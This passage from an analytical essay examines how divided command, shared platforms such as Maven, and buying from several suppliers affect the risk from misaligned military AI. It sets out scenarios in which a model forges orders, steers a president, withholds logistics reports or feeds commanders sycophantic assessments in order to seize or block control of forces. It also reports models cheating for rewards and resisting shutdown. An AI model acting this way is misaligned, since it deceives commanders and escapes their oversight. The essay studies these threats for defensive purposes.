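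Lim argues that purges also corrupt the data that military AI depends on, because frightened officers exaggerate their units' readiness. Software could then turn their false reports into what looks like an objective assessment. Talmadge describes the same reluctance to report bad news in armies that fear coups. An AI model can add to the problem through *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June 2026 PLA Daily called sycophancy a "severe threat" on the battlefield (Liu 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

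### One platform for every command

A shared platform can connect parts of a military that a divided command structure keeps separate. Maven has spread to every combatant command and to the National Guard Bureau, which links the state Guard forces with the Pentagon. James Mazol said in the speech Harper reported that "everybody wants this". Vincent describes Maven as the centre of a plan to merge fragmented command-and-control systems into one operating picture so that commanders can decide faster.

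A shared software platform can cross the boundaries between services. Marine headquarters that serve a combatant command, for example, get their Maven accounts through that command. Chains of command stay legally separate on such a platform, but officers in different chains may see the same map.

The Chinese military's Information Support Force is creating a network that uses AI and cloud computing to combine data from operational units, according to Defense One (2025). A commander, a commissar and a neighbouring headquarters could all end up relying on the same network.

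The case for a common picture is strong because a headquarters that sees its neighbours' data may notice a local mistake, such as a planning tool that lists working trucks as broken. Sharing would also expose a misaligned model that worked in only one headquarters. But a model inside the shared platform could alter what every headquarters sees. Iraq's only security chief was similarly able to plot because no other agency was watching him.

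The military could keep part of the speed and preserve some independence. For example, the National Guard Bureau could use Maven every day while a small section kept its own feeds and software and compared its map with Maven's once a week. The section would cost money and rarely find a discrepancy, so it would be easy to cut from the budget.

### Buying from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They focus on small groups of people who use AI to seize power, but the proposal might also help against unintended misalignment.

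Suppose each of three systems has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If the systems are independent, the probability that all three are misaligned is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent, and the probability that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

The first figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that a common flaw, such as a fault in a shared base model, makes all three misaligned with probability *s*. Otherwise each has its own chance *r* of being misaligned, chosen so that each system's total risk stays at 5 percent. The chance that all three are misaligned is then

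s + (1 − s)r³.

| Risk from a common flaw (s) | At least one misaligned | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 9.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If one of the five percentage points comes from a flaw shared by all three systems, they are about 80 times as likely to all be misaligned as they would be if their flaws were independent. In the last row, using three suppliers makes the military no safer than using one.

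How the military divides the work matters as much as the number of suppliers. If three systems each draft a plan for the same operation, a commander can compare them, and one bad draft may stand out. This protection fails if two or three are misaligned, though independent systems would rarely have the same goal. But if one system manages fuel, another transport and a third communications, any of them could stop an artillery battery. If each system independently has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of the three is misaligned is 14 percent. Separate suppliers therefore make misalignment more likely but less severe, because a single misaligned system doing all three jobs would control all three functions.

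AI models from different suppliers probably do not fail independently. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a strong tendency to cheat for rewards. It also reports that xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly went through an unprecedented amount of reinforcement learning, often ignored instructions and resisted shutdown. The three companies had adopted similar training methods, and their models developed related faults. Later OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved less, so developers can reduce such faults.

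Different models can repeat the same error if they receive the same data. If Maven fails to detect a truck, three planners that all rely on its detections will miss it too. The Pentagon changed the language models inside Maven in 2026 but kept Palantir's platform, so it has more choice of models than of platforms.

Running several systems also takes more computing power. Mazol said secure computing is very expensive and one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It could save money by using a second supplier only for the largest decisions, such as campaign plans, and limiting how many headquarters take their plans from one base model.

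### Delegated initiative

Command can be divided all the way down to captains and sergeants. Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. On the morning of 6 June 1944, General Omar Bradley waited on a ship off Omaha Beach with so little news that he considered sending the later waves of troops elsewhere. Meanwhile, small groups of soldiers, often led by whichever officer or sergeant was there, had climbed the bluffs behind the beach without waiting for Bradley to understand the battle.

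Telling officers the purpose of an operation helps units carry on when a model drops messages and resist forged orders. A captain who knows that the purpose is to protect a town will question an order to shell it, while one trained to follow instructions exactly may not.

But her unit still needs fuel and shells, and it follows the intent of a commander whom a model may already have steered. She may also use the same software as headquarters, as many Marines now can. A shared picture of the battlefield also tempts generals to direct small units themselves, which can leave junior leaders with little practice at making decisions.

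Regimes that distrust their officers also find it hard to delegate, as Talmadge points out. Chinese military writers have complained for about a decade that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. An army with that problem has more reason to turn to AI and fewer officers who could command without it.

### Directing, steering and blocking a divided force

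Suppose a model tried to occupy an American city using an Army brigade and National Guard units from three states. To direct them with forged orders, it would have to deceive an Army chain of command and three governors and their staffs, any of whom could expose it with a telephone call. Separate chains of command and separate suppliers are most useful in cases like this, where the model succeeds only if all of them fail.

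If the model steered the president instead, it would need only one decision. The president could call the Guard units into federal service and give the brigade a lawful order, and each chain would carry out its part. Dividing command doesn't prevent this because all the chains lead to the president, as China's lead to Xi's commission. Separate intelligence agencies could still warn the president if they had their own information, but the president would have to listen.

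Divided command would help a model trying to keep forces out of a city that needed them. It could mislead one governor, delay one agency's approval or hold back one service's trucks, and the others might wait. Every combatant command also depends on U.S. Transportation Command, so a shortage that went unreported there could affect all of them. Giving each unit control of its own fuel and ammunition would protect better against such blocking than adding another chain of command.
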